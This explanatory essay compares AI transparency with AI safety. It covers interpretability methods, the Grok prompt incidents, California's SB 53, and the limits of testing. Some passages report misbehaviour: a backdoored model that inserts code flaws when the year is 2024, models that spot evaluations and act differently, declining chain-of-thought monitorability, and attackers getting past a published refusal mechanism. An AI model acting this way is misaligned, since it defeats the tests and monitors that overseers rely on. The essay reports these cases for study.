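# The difference between AI transparency and AI safety, and whether explaining a system makes it safer

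## How AI models work inside, and the tools for reading them

Transparency in artificial intelligence (AI) means making a system, or how its developer built it, visible to someone. For example, a company might publish test results for regulators, or a researcher might inspect the system's internal workings. Safety means that the system has a low enough chance of causing serious harm. The two are separate properties, but people often discuss them together because they expect that engineers can correct what they understand. How much transparency can improve safety depends partly on what is inside a modern AI model and how well anyone can read it.

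### What training produces

Most current AI systems are neural networks. The best known are large language models, such as the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude, which write text by repeatedly predicting the next token (a word or a piece of a word). A neural network turns its input into numbers and passes them through many layers of simple arithmetic. The adjustable numbers in that arithmetic are the model's *weights*, and a large model has billions of them. Developers choose the network's design, the training data and a rule for scoring predictions, but they don't set the weights themselves. An automatic procedure adjusts the weights a little at a time until the predictions are good. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) says, "We design the rules of training, but not the specific behaviors that emerge."

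Simpler systems do not have this problem. In *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, Rudner and Toner (2021) give the example of an autopilot that follows if-then rules, where an engineer can look back and see which rule fired. Their other example is a linear model that predicts salary from age and years of schooling. It has one number for each factor, so a large number for age means that age strongly affects the prediction. The weights in a deep network do not correspond to factors in this way, because each one acts through its connections to many others. Rudner and Toner think "black box" is not quite the right term for such a network, since researchers understand the mathematical operations and can easily look up any weight. They lack a way to connect billions of values to concepts that people care about. Full access to the weights is therefore not enough to understand the network, even for its developer.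 According to *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), developers need only design the training process, and they almost never understand the mechanisms it produces.

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) gives a small example of a learned mechanism. Nobody programmed Claude to do arithmetic, yet it can add 36 and 59 without writing out any steps. Anthropic's researchers found two parallel paths inside the model, one that estimates the answer's rough size and another that computes the last digit exactly. When they asked Claude how it had reached 95, it instead described the method taught in school, carrying the 1.

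To find those paths the researchers had to look at *activations*, the numbers a model computes internally while it processes an input. Weights stay the same from one input to the next, while activations change with every input. In a transformer, the design that nearly all large language models use, each token has its own long list of activations, and every layer adds something to that list:

activations after a layer = activations before it + attention output + MLP output

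Attention brings in information from other tokens, and the MLP (multi-layer perceptron) transforms the information already at each token. Layers add to the token's list of numbers instead of overwriting it, so researchers can ask what each component contributed. This is a large part of why transformers can be studied this way.

### Testing from outside and reading from inside

A *behavioural test*, or black-box test, uses only a model's inputs and outputs. Examples include benchmarks and red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke bad outputs. Such tests are quick and cheap, and they work on models whose internals are secret. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability research for AI safety, points out their basic limit. Two models can give identical answers on a test set even when one uses a robust method and the other uses a shortcut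 that fails elsewhere.

*White-box access* means access to a model's weights and activations. Developers have it for their own models. Outsiders usually have it only for models whose weights are public.

The *written chain of thought* is the step-by-step reasoning that many models write out before a final answer. Reading it counts as a black-box method because the model produces this text as output, even though it can look like a view of the inside. OpenAI finds these texts informative about concerning behaviour such as deception, but warns that relying on them fully is brittle. Recent models already show signs of this. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning down, and that OpenAI found the chain of thought of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that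 of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

### Probes, and a worked example

With white-box access, the obvious first step is to examine single neurons, each of which is one entry in a list of activations. But single neurons are often hard to interpret, because many respond to several seemingly unrelated things. Researchers have therefore looked for *directions*, which are combinations of many activations that rise and fall with a concept. Barez and colleagues treat the idea that concepts correspond to directions as a useful approximation, with good support for some concepts and known counterexamples for others.

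A *probe* is a simple classifier that researchers train to read a property from activations. They collect activations from examples with known labels, such as true and false statements, and fit a direction that separates the two groups. A flexible enough probe can score well by fitting noise, so Barez and colleagues recommend using simple probes and comparing their scores with those of the same probes trained on random labels.

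The usual score for a probe or other detector is the *AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the chance that a randomly chosen positive example gets a higher reading than a randomly chosen negative one. Suppose a probe for lies gives readings of 2.2 and 1.5 for two lies, and 1.8 and 0.3 for two honest answers. The lie has the higher reading in three of the four possible pairs of a lie and an honest answer, so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.

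The arithmetic of a probe is easy to follow in a toy model that has only two activations. Let the activations be a = (1, 2) and the probe's direction w = (0.6, 0.8). The reading is the dot product, which multiplies matching entries and adds the results:

w·a = 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 2 = 2.2

To erase what the probe reads, subtract the part of a that lies along w. Since w has length 1 (0.36 + 0.64 = 1), that part is 2.2w = (1.32, 1.76), which leaves

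(1, 2) − (1.32, 1.76) = (−0.32, 0.24)

The new reading is 0.6 × (−0.32) + 0.8 × 0.24 = 0. For a direction w whose length isn't 1, the formula is a − (a·w / ‖w‖²) w.

The subtraction would bring the reading to zero for any direction, including one chosen at random, so a zero reading doesn't show that the model's output has changed. Whether the model now writes something different depends on what its later layers do with (−0.32, 0.24) in place of (1, 2), and the only way to find out is to run the model.

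### What happens when researchers run the experiment

In *Amnesic Probing* (2020), Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues studied BERT, an early language model that predicts words from their context. They fitted a probe for a grammatical property, removed the direction the probe had found, and fitted a new probe to what remained. They repeated this until no probe did noticeably better than always guessing the most common label. Then they measured how well BERT still predicted words. Before any removal, it was right 94% of the time. As a control, they also removed an equal number of random directions, since any damage might hurt the model.

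| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word prediction after removing the property | Word prediction after removing random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relations | 76% | 738 | 7% | 12% |
| Part of speech, fine-grained | 90% | 585 | 12% | 56% |
| Part of speech, coarse | 92% | 264 | 62% | 90% |
| Start of a phrase | 85% | 36 | 94% | 94% |

The last row matters most for the use of probes. A probe could find the start of a phrase with 85% accuracy, compared with 59% for always guessing the more common label, but removing that information did not affect the model's predictions. Across all the properties, probe accuracy had no significant correlation with how much removing a property worsened the predictions.

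The coarse part-of-speech result is the clearest positive finding, because random removal did so little damage there. The largest drop, for grammatical relations, is much harder to interpret, because removing 738 of BERT's 768 activation dimensions at random did almost as much damage. When Elazar and colleagues supplied the grammatical labels again and retrained the final step, accuracy recovered only to 74%, so the procedure had evidently removed other information as well. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) addresses this weakness by testing two other removal methods, on the hypothesis that they target the information more precisely.

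An unchanged output is not conclusive either, because the model may hold a second copy of the information elsewhere or reach the same answer another way, as Barez and colleagues note. The phrase result shows only that BERT could do without those 36 directions at that point in the network, and it may still use phrase boundaries.

*Steering* means changing a model's activations while it runs, usually by adding a direction, in order to change its output. In the toy model, adding 2w turns (1, 2) into (2.2, 3.6) and raises the reading from 2.2 to 4.2. To find a direction, researchers often average the activations on examples of the behaviour they want and subtract the average on examples of the opposite behaviour. Here too, they test the result by checking the output. In one of Anthropic's experiments, Claude was about to end a line of verse with "rabbit", but ended it with "habit" when the researchers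 subtracted the activity that represented the rabbit concept.

### Sparse autoencoders and circuits

A probe can find only the concepts researchers choose to look for, but a *sparse autoencoder* doesn't need a list of concepts in advance. It is a second network that converts a model's activations into a much longer list of *features*, nearly all of them zero for any given input, and is trained to rebuild the original activations from that list. Training penalises both rebuilding errors and feature activity, which pushes the network to describe each input with just a few features. People, or another language model, then look at the inputs on which a feature is most active and give it a label such as "praise" or "Python code". That label is a guess about what the feature responds to, and Barez and colleagues caution that many extracted features may play no causal role in the model.

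A *circuit* is a set of components and the connections between them that together produce a particular behaviour. In one unusually complete example, OpenAI researchers trained small language models with the vast majority of weights forced to zero, so that each neuron had few connections. They then looked for the part of a model that closes a string of text in Python code with the same type of quotation mark, single or double, that opened it. The circuit they found includes two MLP neurons that detect a quotation mark and classify its type, and an attention step that copies the type to the end of the string. The circuit still did the task when the researchers removed everything else in the model, and the model failed when they deleted the circuit's few connections.

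This is about as good as explanations of neural networks currently get, but it covers only the choice between two punctuation marks. The models studied were far smaller than leading ones, and large parts of their computation remain unexplained. Commercial models take longer to analyze, and the results are less complete. In 2025 Anthropic reported that its method captured only a fraction of the computation even on short prompts, and that a person needed a few hours to understand the result for a prompt of tens of words.

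### From image networks to language models

Interpretability research tries to find out what a trained model computes and why it behaves as it does. Its modern form took shape in the 2010s with pictures of what image-recognition networks respond to, such as edges in the early layers and more complex patterns deeper in. Researchers then studied language models, first with probes and later with circuits, and by 2024 they were using sparse autoencoders to extract millions of features from large models. More recently, some leading teams have set aside the aim of reverse-engineering whole models to work on nearer-term safety problems. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes this change at Google DeepMind, and the update by Lindsey describes it at Anthropic.

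*Behind the Curtain* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that every leading AI company now has a team whose job is to work out what its models are doing, and that the companies admit they do not fully understand the models.

Researchers disagree about how hard the remaining work is. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay from October 2026, Cammarata argues that the field misread its early evidence and that most neurons are legible. He says a well-known neuron in an image network that responded to both cats and cars was detecting a V shape common to both. By his preliminary count, roughly 90% of neurons in Qwen3-32B, a language model with public weights, have one main job, though he adds that the figure depends on the threshold chosen. If he is right, researchers could study networks directly and would need sparse autoencoders less. *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising a report in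 MIT Technology Review, includes two sceptical replies. Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center said researchers understand under 0.01% of top models' inner workings. The two percentages conflict less than they seem to, since a person could name the job of nearly every neuron in a model and still not know how billions of connections between them produce a given answer.

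## What AI transparency means

People use the word "transparency" for at least four things. *Disclosure* means that a developer publishes facts about a system. *Access* means that the developer gives people the system's weights or code. *Explanation* means that a person receives an account of why the system produced a particular output. *Understanding of the mechanism* means that researchers work out how the system computes its outputs.

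| Sense | What is visible | To whom | What the viewer can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Facts the developer publishes, such as test results, instructions or incidents | The public, or sometimes only a regulator | Compare developers, question their choices, prepare for a risk |
| Access | Weights, code or both | The developer's staff, approved outsiders, or everyone if the files are public | Run, test and modify the system |
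| Explanation | Reasons for one output | The system's user, or a person the output affects | Accept, question or contest the output |
| Understanding | How parts of the model produce a behaviour | Researchers, usually with access | Predict behaviour in new cases and try to change it |

A system can have some of these without the rest. Claude could tell a user that it added 36 and 59 by carrying the 1, but researchers who traced the computation found that it used a different method. Receiving an explanation therefore doesn't guarantee that the explanation is true.

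### The NIST definitions

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) distinguishes transparency from safety in its AI Risk Management Framework. The framework's chapter *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023) lists seven characteristics of trustworthy AI, with separate entries for "safe", "accountable and transparent" and "explainable and interpretable".

In NIST's framework, a safe system does not endanger human life, health, property or the environment "under defined conditions". Transparency is the extent to which information about a system and its outputs is available to the people who interact with it, whether or not they know they are doing so. This information can range from design decisions and training data to who decided to deploy the system, and when. Explainability concerns the mechanisms by which the system works, and interpretability concerns what its output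 means, given its purpose. NIST also distinguishes these last three concepts by the questions they can help people answer. Transparency covers what happened in the system, explainability covers how it made a decision, and interpretability covers why it made that decision and what the decision means to the user.

Researchers use these terms differently from NIST. Their "interpretability research", for example, is closer to what NIST calls explainability. *Aligning AI Through Internal Understanding* (Sengupta, Seth and Sankarapu, 2025) uses "explainability" for any readable justification of an output, even one that doesn't reflect the model's real logic, and "transparency" for the ability to inspect a model's design, training data or weights. A promise of "explainable AI" can therefore mean different things, depending on whose definition the company uses.

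NIST warns that a transparent system is not necessarily accurate, secure or fair, but that it is difficult to tell whether an opaque system is any of these. It says safe operation improves with clear information for the organisations that deploy a system, and with documentation of risks based on real incidents. It also lists realistic testing, real-time monitoring and the ability to shut down or modify a system. A developer could publish a great deal without having any of these three in place. NIST is now revising the framework.

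### Lipton's distinctions

NIST's question of "how" needs dividing further, because there are several ways to know how a model works. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, wrote in response to papers that called some models interpretable without defining the term. He first separated transparency, which answers "how does the model work?", from post-hoc explanation, which answers "what else can the model tell me?" He then divided transparency into three levels:

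- *Simulatability* applies to the whole model. A person can take the input and the model's parameters and work through every calculation in a reasonable time.
- *Decomposability* applies to the parts. Each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive meaning.
- *Algorithmic transparency* applies to the training procedure. For a linear model, mathematicians can prove that training will settle on a unique solution. They had no such guarantee for deep networks.

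Even the second level can mislead. In Lipton's example, a linear model of flu risk may give vaccination a positive or negative weight, depending on whether the model's inputs also include old age, infancy and immune deficiency. Someone who read a positive weight on its own could conclude that the vaccine causes flu.

Post-hoc explanations include written justifications, highlighted regions of an image and similar past cases. They can explain opaque models without reducing their accuracy. People can explain their own decisions only in this way, since humans have none of the three forms of transparency. Lipton worried that a developer who tunes explanations to satisfy people might, deliberately or not, produce plausible but misleading ones.

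### Public weights and a readable tree

Two examples don't fit these definitions neatly. The first is a large language model with public weights, such as Qwen3-32B. Anyone can download it, run it, probe its activations or train it further without asking its developer, so it is about as transparent as a model can be in the sense of access.

The 32-billion-weight model is not simulatable. Producing one token takes roughly one multiplication per weight, so a person doing one multiplication per second without a break would need about a thousand years. Whether the model is decomposable is more debatable, given Cammarata's preliminary count of its neurons. Sengupta and colleagues wrote in 2025 that circuit tracing was not yet tractable for models with hundreds of billions of parameters. Public weights have the benefit of letting many more people try to understand the model, but they don't come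 with an explanation of what it will do.

The second example is a small decision tree, which sorts cases by asking a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether a patient's blood pressure is above 150. Anyone can follow it, as long as it stays small. If every path has *d* questions, the tree has 2^*d* endings:

- With 4 questions per path, there are 16 endings, and the whole tree fits on a page.
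- With 20 questions per path, there are 1,048,576 endings. A person can still trace one decision in 20 steps, but cannot take in the tree.

Lipton noticed that a person can follow one prediction without understanding the whole model, and concluded that a deep decision tree could be less transparent than a compact neural network. For the same reason, *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026), which compares readable models, limits the depth of its ordinary decision trees.

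A tree that passes all these tests can still be dangerous. Lipton describes a model that predicted deaths from pneumonia and rated patients with asthma as lower-risk. The pattern in the data was real, because these patients had received more aggressive treatment. A hospital that used the predictions to decide whom to treat first would have given them less care. In a tree, this rule would be a single readable line, but a reader could see the danger only by knowing two facts that aren't in the tree: how hospitals had treated the patients in the data and how the new hospital planned to use the predictions. A doctor who knew both facts could find the line and remove it, which is much harder when the same pattern is spread across a network's weights.

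### Seeing is not knowing

Ananny and Crawford (2018), in *Seeing without knowing*, make a broader version of this criticism. They argue that most calls for transparency assume that observing a system produces insight, that insight produces knowledge, and that knowledge lets people govern the system. They list ten limitations of this ideal. For example, an organisation can bury an important document under thousands of unimportant ones. People may learn of a harmful practice but have no power to stop it. Software also changes, so even the complete code and data would describe a system only at one moment.

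In one of their examples, Google's photo app labelled Black people "gorillas", and even the engineers, who had total access to the system, could not say precisely where the problem arose.

Ananny and Crawford accept that holding a system accountable may require access to its code, but they argue that investigators also need to study the people and institutions around the code. *Transparent to whom?* (2018) adds that nobody can hold an algorithm accountable without a critical audience. Ananny and Crawford make a historical and conceptual argument, so they identify ways transparency can fail without measuring how often it does.

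### Grok's published instructions

Events in 2025 tested disclosure in practice. Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, has a *system prompt* like other chatbots, a set of instructions in ordinary language that the developer supplies along with the user's message. In May 2025 Grok began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa when people asked about baseball or taxes. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the prompt. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reported that xAI would publish its prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code, so that the public could comment on every change. The company also said it would stop employees from changing prompts without review and set up a round-the-clock team to catch bad answers that automated systems had missed.

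xAI did publish the prompts. Over the July 4 weekend it added an instruction to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect", as Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, recounts. The Verge, a technology news site, reported the change on July 7. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time that night, xAI made a separate software update. On July 8 Grok posted antisemitic comments, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". That same morning, with the update live, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *Users accuse Elon Musk’s Grok of a rightward tilt*, was reporting on the prompt change that everyone could see. xAI disabled the chatbot after the update had been running for 16 hours.

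Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes xAI's explanation that an update had unintentionally restored a set of old instructions. One told Grok that it was not afraid to offend people who are politically correct, and another told it to reflect the tone of the post it was answering. A system prompt is probably the most readable part of an AI system, yet xAI's engineers could not tell from reading it which lines had caused the behavior and had to run experiments to find out.

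xAI's explanation also leaves it unclear how much the public could have known. Either the old lines were missing from GitHub, so readers had an incomplete copy of the instructions in use, or the lines were there and no reader's warning stopped them from taking effect. Because the published July instruction resembles one of the old lines, outsiders cannot easily tell how much each contributed and have only xAI's account to rely on.

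Publishing the prompts did make xAI's choices easier to trace. The New York Times compared prompt changes with Grok's answers and found that by July 11 xAI's updates had moved the answers to the right on more than half of the questions, according to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers*. Grok still leaned left on abortion and discrimination, so the prompts did not fully determine its answers. When xAI adjusted the prompts again in mid-July, it posted the details on GitHub, in a statement that Willison (2025) reproduced.

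Publication did not give anyone outside xAI the power to block a change. It also covered only one part of the system. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes deeply for Grok's horrific behavior* pointed out that little was still known about Grok's training data or how xAI shaped its behaviour. Of the measures xAI had promised in May, only review and monitoring could have stopped the posts directly, and neither did so before Grok had published them to a large audience.

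### Cotra's case for public evidence

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, an organisation that evaluates leading AI models, wants disclosure with a more definite audience and use. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026), which she wrote in September in a personal capacity, is about the risk that humans lose control of AI systems. She thinks that reducing this risk to an acceptable level will probably require shared technical standards for every company. Nobody can write good standards without knowing how large the risk is now, what companies are doing about it and how well that works.

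Many people want outside auditors to verify companies' safety claims. Cotra thinks this is premature because the claims are too vague to confirm or refute. Researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model might try to undermine human control, and when a model scores well on a behavioural test, they can't easily tell whether training merely taught it to pass. Cotra wants companies and outside investigators to produce much more concrete evidence first, and to publish as much of it as possible along with their conclusions.

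She expects three benefits. Companies could learn about one another's safety methods in enough detail to try them, which they can rarely do in private because legal and social obstacles discourage sharing with competitors. Outside scientists, who stand to gain less from fast development, could help decide which risks are acceptable. Readers could also judge the evaluators, so a company would gain less from choosing a friendly one.

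Cotra acknowledges the obstacles. METR's report on an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, described its methods but left out its prompts and code. Her earlier essay, *Total research transparency would be nice* (2026), describes METR's work on a broader report about risks at several companies. METR had to show in advance that each piece of information it wanted to publish was relevant to the risk, and it could not ask open-ended questions such as how a company trains its models. Companies could redact what they had shared, and for months only a few METR employees could discuss all of it. A friend compared this to inspecting a building's security by asking the owners whether they know of any unlocked doors, instead of asking for the blueprints.

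Ideally, she would like outsiders to see nearly everything that a company's own researchers see. She concedes that this would wipe out extremely valuable intellectual property and much of the US lead over China, so she expects something more limited. Her argument adds what was missing in the Grok case, which was readers with the expertise to interpret the evidence and a reason to use it. But she is predicting how standards develop, and she has no data showing that companies that publish more have fewer accidents.

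### What California's law requires

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, is the law most directly relevant here. It covers developers of models that took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations to train, and puts its heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. It focuses on "catastrophic risk", meaning a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. The incident must involve a model helping with weapons of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control.

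| What the developer must provide | Who sees it | When |
|---|---|---|
| A framework for managing catastrophic risk (large developers) | The public | Reviewed yearly; material changes within 30 days |
| A report on each new model, with its intended uses and, for large developers, summaries of risk assessments | The public | Before release or at the same time |
| Summaries of risks from using models inside the company (large developers) | The state's Office of Emergency Services, in confidence | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule |
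| Reports of critical safety incidents | The Office of Emergency Services | Within 15 days of discovery |
| Warning of an imminent risk of death or serious injury | An appropriate authority, such as the police | Within 24 hours |

Developers may redact trade secrets and security-sensitive details, but must describe and justify the redactions. The law also protects employees who report serious dangers, so the state can learn some information that the company wants to keep private.

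California's *SB 53* sets no standard for how safe a model must be. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) explained in its analysis of the bill that developers need only say whether and how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. Before passage, legislators dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030 and moved assessments of internal use out of public view. The law does require large developers to follow the frameworks they publish. Under section 22757.15 of California's Business and Professions Code, a developer that breaks its framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, though only the state's Attorney General can sue. Because a company's promises are enforceable, it has a reason to promise little.

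The law defines an incident narrowly. Most categories require actual harm, and some require death or bodily injury. Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reported that a hacking incident involving OpenAI fell outside the law, and that State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, called this a mistake. In 2027, the state will begin publishing reports on the incidents that do count, but CalMatters, a California news organisation, notes that these will be anonymous, so readers won't know which models were involved.

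New York and Illinois have since passed similar laws, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). California has added rules for auditors, but *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) notes that none of them requires a developer to undergo an audit.

### Decisions that disclosure can inform

Even limited disclosure gives some people information they can act on. A hospital or software company can check a model's stated uses and restrictions before building on it. If a developer discloses that its model can explain new ways to make biological weapons, biosecurity officials can start to prepare defences. Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI* describes this use of disclosure as urgent. An emergency office can use incident reports to decide where to respond, and the Attorney General can compare a company's conduct with its published framework. Legislators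 can use the same material to decide whether to widen the law.

California requires only summaries of the assessments and their results. Cotra's audience would need more, because a scientist who wants to know whether a safety method works must see how the developer tested it.

This law leaves the decision to release a model with its developer and gives California officials no authority to stop the release, even if they read an alarming report. The model may already be in use by the time they read it, since the developer may publish the report on release day.

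## What AI safety means, and why transparency is expected to bring it

California's law makes large developers publish how they manage catastrophic risk, but lets them decide how much of it is acceptable. Every definition of safety has to address how much risk is acceptable, since almost nothing useful is free of risk. ISO/IEC Guide 51, an international standard, defines safety as freedom from risk that is not tolerable. Risk combines the probability of a harm with its severity, as Singhal explains in *The Conscience Fallacy* (2026), and society's current values determine how much of it is tolerable. Most people would accept a one-in-a-thousand chance that a program misspells a word, but not the same chance that it gets a drug dose wrong. Nobody has settled what level of risk is tolerable for AI. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) argues that this gap has helped AI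 developers promote frameworks that depart from long-established military standards.

Definitions also differ over the conditions in which a system must be safe. NIST's covers only "defined conditions", while *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) defines AI safety as avoiding unintended harm despite uncertainty about inputs, goals, training data or deployment conditions. The difference is large for chatbots, because people use them for things that no developer has listed. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, considers it intractable to assess such a general system because it has so many uses, each with its own risks. She proposes that developers first state the conditions they designed the system for, as makers of self-driving cars do, and then assess the risks within those conditions and the ways the system might leave them.

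Stating the conditions of use makes it possible to assess a system's safety, but some people will use the system outside those conditions. Under Guide 51, designers should anticipate reasonably foreseeable misuse. Safety is therefore best understood as a low enough chance of serious harm across the conditions in which people will actually use a system, tested or not. A chatbot labeled "not for medical use" isn't safe if thousands of people ask it about their medicines anyway and it gives dangerous answers.

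### Reliability, security and alignment

People often call a system safe when it is only reliable, secure or aligned with what somebody wanted. This invented program, which controls the outside doors of a building, has all of these properties and is still dangerous:

```
if the alarm is sounding:
    lock the outside doors
otherwise:
    leave them unlocked
```

The owner asked for this rule to keep burglars from escaping. Later, an electrician connects the smoke detectors to the same alarm, so in a fire the program will lock everyone inside.

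NIST defines *reliability* as the ability to perform as required, without failure, for a given time and under given conditions. The door program is perfectly reliable. Nancy Leveson, who has worked on software safety for nearly 40 years, warns in a column for Communications of the ACM against treating reliability as safety. Her example is a gun, which is just as reliable when fired in a crowded mall as in an empty desert. Guidance software that was safe in the Ariane 4 rocket led to an explosion when engineers reused it in Ariane 5. In the hundreds of software-related accidents Leveson has seen, she has never found one in which the requirements were correct, complete and safe and only the code was wrong. The door program's fault is also in its requirements, since its code does exactly what the owner ordered.

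A safe system can also include an unreliable part. Weather forecasts for pilots can be wrong fairly often without making flying unsafe, as long as crews carry spare fuel and can divert. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025), which also mentions aviation weather prediction, concludes that high reliability is neither sufficient nor necessary for AI safety.

*Security* differs from safety in the direction of the harm. Khlaaf describes safety as protecting the surroundings from the system, and security as protecting the system from its surroundings, such as attackers. Even if nobody could hack the door program, it would still lock people in a burning building. Singhal applies a similar distinction to the safety frameworks of leading AI developers and concludes that they are mostly about security, because each developer sets limits for its own model and checks whether the model stays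 within them, whereas safety depends on what society will tolerate and on everyone who deploys or uses the model. This criticism is fair about who sets the limits but less convincing about what the frameworks contain, since they also cover harm to the outside world, such as help with biological weapons. Singhal accepts that keeping a model away from dangerous tools can lower real risk.

*Alignment* means that a system's goals and behaviour match human intentions or values. Khlaaf treats it as a kind of system requirement, a statement of what people want the system to do, and argues that a system can meet such a requirement and still cause harm. For example, a self-driving car might be required to get into the correct lane before a turn. The corresponding safety requirement is that the car must not cross a lane boundary if this would make another road user brake, speed up or corner at more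 than 2 metres per second squared.

An alignment researcher could reply that the owner never wanted to trap people in a fire, so an aligned program would have opened the doors. If alignment includes everything people would want on reflection, it comes much closer to safety. Khlaaf answers that even well-meant specifications lead to hazards nobody has explored, so developers still need a separate risk assessment. A misaligned system can also be safe if it has no way to do serious harm.

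### What a clean test result allows

Suppose a developer tests a model 10,000 times and sees no harmful output. If the true failure rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of this clean result is

(1 − p)^10,000

To find the 95% upper bound on the failure rate, set this chance to 5% and solve for p. Taking logarithms gives

10,000 × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.0

For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so p is about 3/10,000. If the true rate were any higher, the developer would have had less than a 5% chance of seeing no failures. Statisticians call this the rule of three, because after n trials without a failure the bound is about 3/n.

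*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) recommends multiplying the failure rate found in testing by the number of uses to estimate how many failures to expect in real use. At a million uses a day, a rate of 3/10,000 means 300 failures a day. The model may fail far less often, or never, but 10,000 clean trials are too few to show that. To lower the bound to one failure a day, the developer would need about 3 million clean trials.

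Public test suites are much smaller. According to *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026), a clean result on 520 prompts still allows a failure rate of up to 0.57%, or about 1 in 174. The largest of the eight suites it covers has 2,100 prompts, and a clean result there allows a rate of up to 0.14%. A model that fails once in a thousand tries has a 73% chance of completing StrongREJECT, a suite of 313 prompts, without a failure.

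The calculation also assumes independent trials, and ten thousand slight variations on one question provide much less evidence than ten thousand different questions. Asking each question only once can also miss failures, because a model that refuses a dangerous request the first time may comply the next. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) repeated the same prompts many times and found failures about 5.5% of the time, even with the model's randomness setting at zero. The estimated failure rate started near zero with few repetitions and settled only after a moderate number.

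The bound's most serious weakness is that it holds only if real use resembles the tests. A *backdoor* is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. In a 2024 experiment that Barez and colleagues describe, researchers trained a language model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. A developer who ran 10,000 tests dated 2023 might see no failures, and would learn nothing about what the model does when the date is 2024. Standard safety training didn't remove the behaviour. The researchers had planted this backdoor deliberately, but AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026) reports that some models can now tell evaluation from deployment and may change their behaviour accordingly.

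Testing can also miss a danger that is easy to see. Leveson points out in her Communications of the ACM column that tests check whether software meets its requirements and cannot show that the requirements are flawed. A tester who followed the owner's rule could set off the alarm 10,000 times, see the doors lock each time, and record every test as a success.

### Transparent or opaque, safe or unsafe

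Anyone can read the door program, so it is a transparent system that is unsafe. The other combinations exist too.

| Combination | Everyday example | AI example |
|---|---|---|
| Transparent and safe | An hourglass | A small decision tree that suggests which books a library should reorder, while a librarian places the orders |
| Transparent and unsafe | A circular saw without a guard | The door program, once the smoke detectors share its alarm |
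| Opaque and safe | Sourdough bread, in the thousands of years before anyone understood yeast | A neural network that groups holiday photos on a phone |
| Opaque and unsafe | An unlabelled bottle of pills | The language model that inserts security flaws when the year is 2024 |

The library and photo systems are safe mainly because they can do little damage, whatever happens inside them. Such easy examples are much harder to find among systems that control something important.

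All four combinations exist, so neither property guarantees the other. Making a particular system more transparent may still make it safer, just as quitting smoking can improve health even though some smokers are healthy. For example, someone who read the door program and knew about the smoke detectors could fix the program in a minute.

### The argument from explanation to safety

The hope is that something similar will work for neural networks. Researchers would find out why a model behaves as it does, recognise a danger and remove its cause. The argument has four premises:

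1. The explanation is faithful, which means that it matches the computation that actually produced the output.
2. The explanation covers enough of the system to reveal a danger or rule one out.
3. People who know the cause of a danger can change it without causing new problems elsewhere.
4. Someone acts on what the explanation reveals.

If all four are true and the system has a danger to find, the explanation makes the system safer.

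Most of this is easy for the door program, because the code is its own explanation, it has only one rule, and changing that rule affects only the doors. Acting on the explanation is the doubtful part, because a reader needs to know about the wiring and have permission to change the program.

With a large language model, every premise is open to doubt. Claude explained that it had carried the 1, but that explanation wasn't faithful. Coverage is hard because ruling out danger requires checking everything that could produce it, whereas one genuine discovery can reveal a danger. Barez and colleagues imagine a team that examines 30% of a model's computations and finds no mechanism for deception, because the mechanism is in the other 70%. Changing a known cause is also hard, because the same part of the network may serve a useful function, or another part may take over its role. Action can fail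 even when everyone can see the problem. Readers could see xAI's new instruction to Grok in July 2025, but they had no power to block it.

The argument depends on all four premises, so moderate doubt about each one means substantial doubt about the argument. If, for illustration, each premise had an 80% chance of being true given that the earlier ones are true, the chance that all four are true would be 0.8⁴, or about 41%.

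Barez and colleagues warn that a partial explanation can make matters worse by giving a developer false confidence in a dangerous model. They also describe how, if researchers publish which internal mechanism makes a model refuse dangerous requests, an attacker with access to the model could write requests that don't activate it. Barez and colleagues don't think this justifies restricting the research, because openness also lets outsiders find flaws.

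### The claim that transparency is enough

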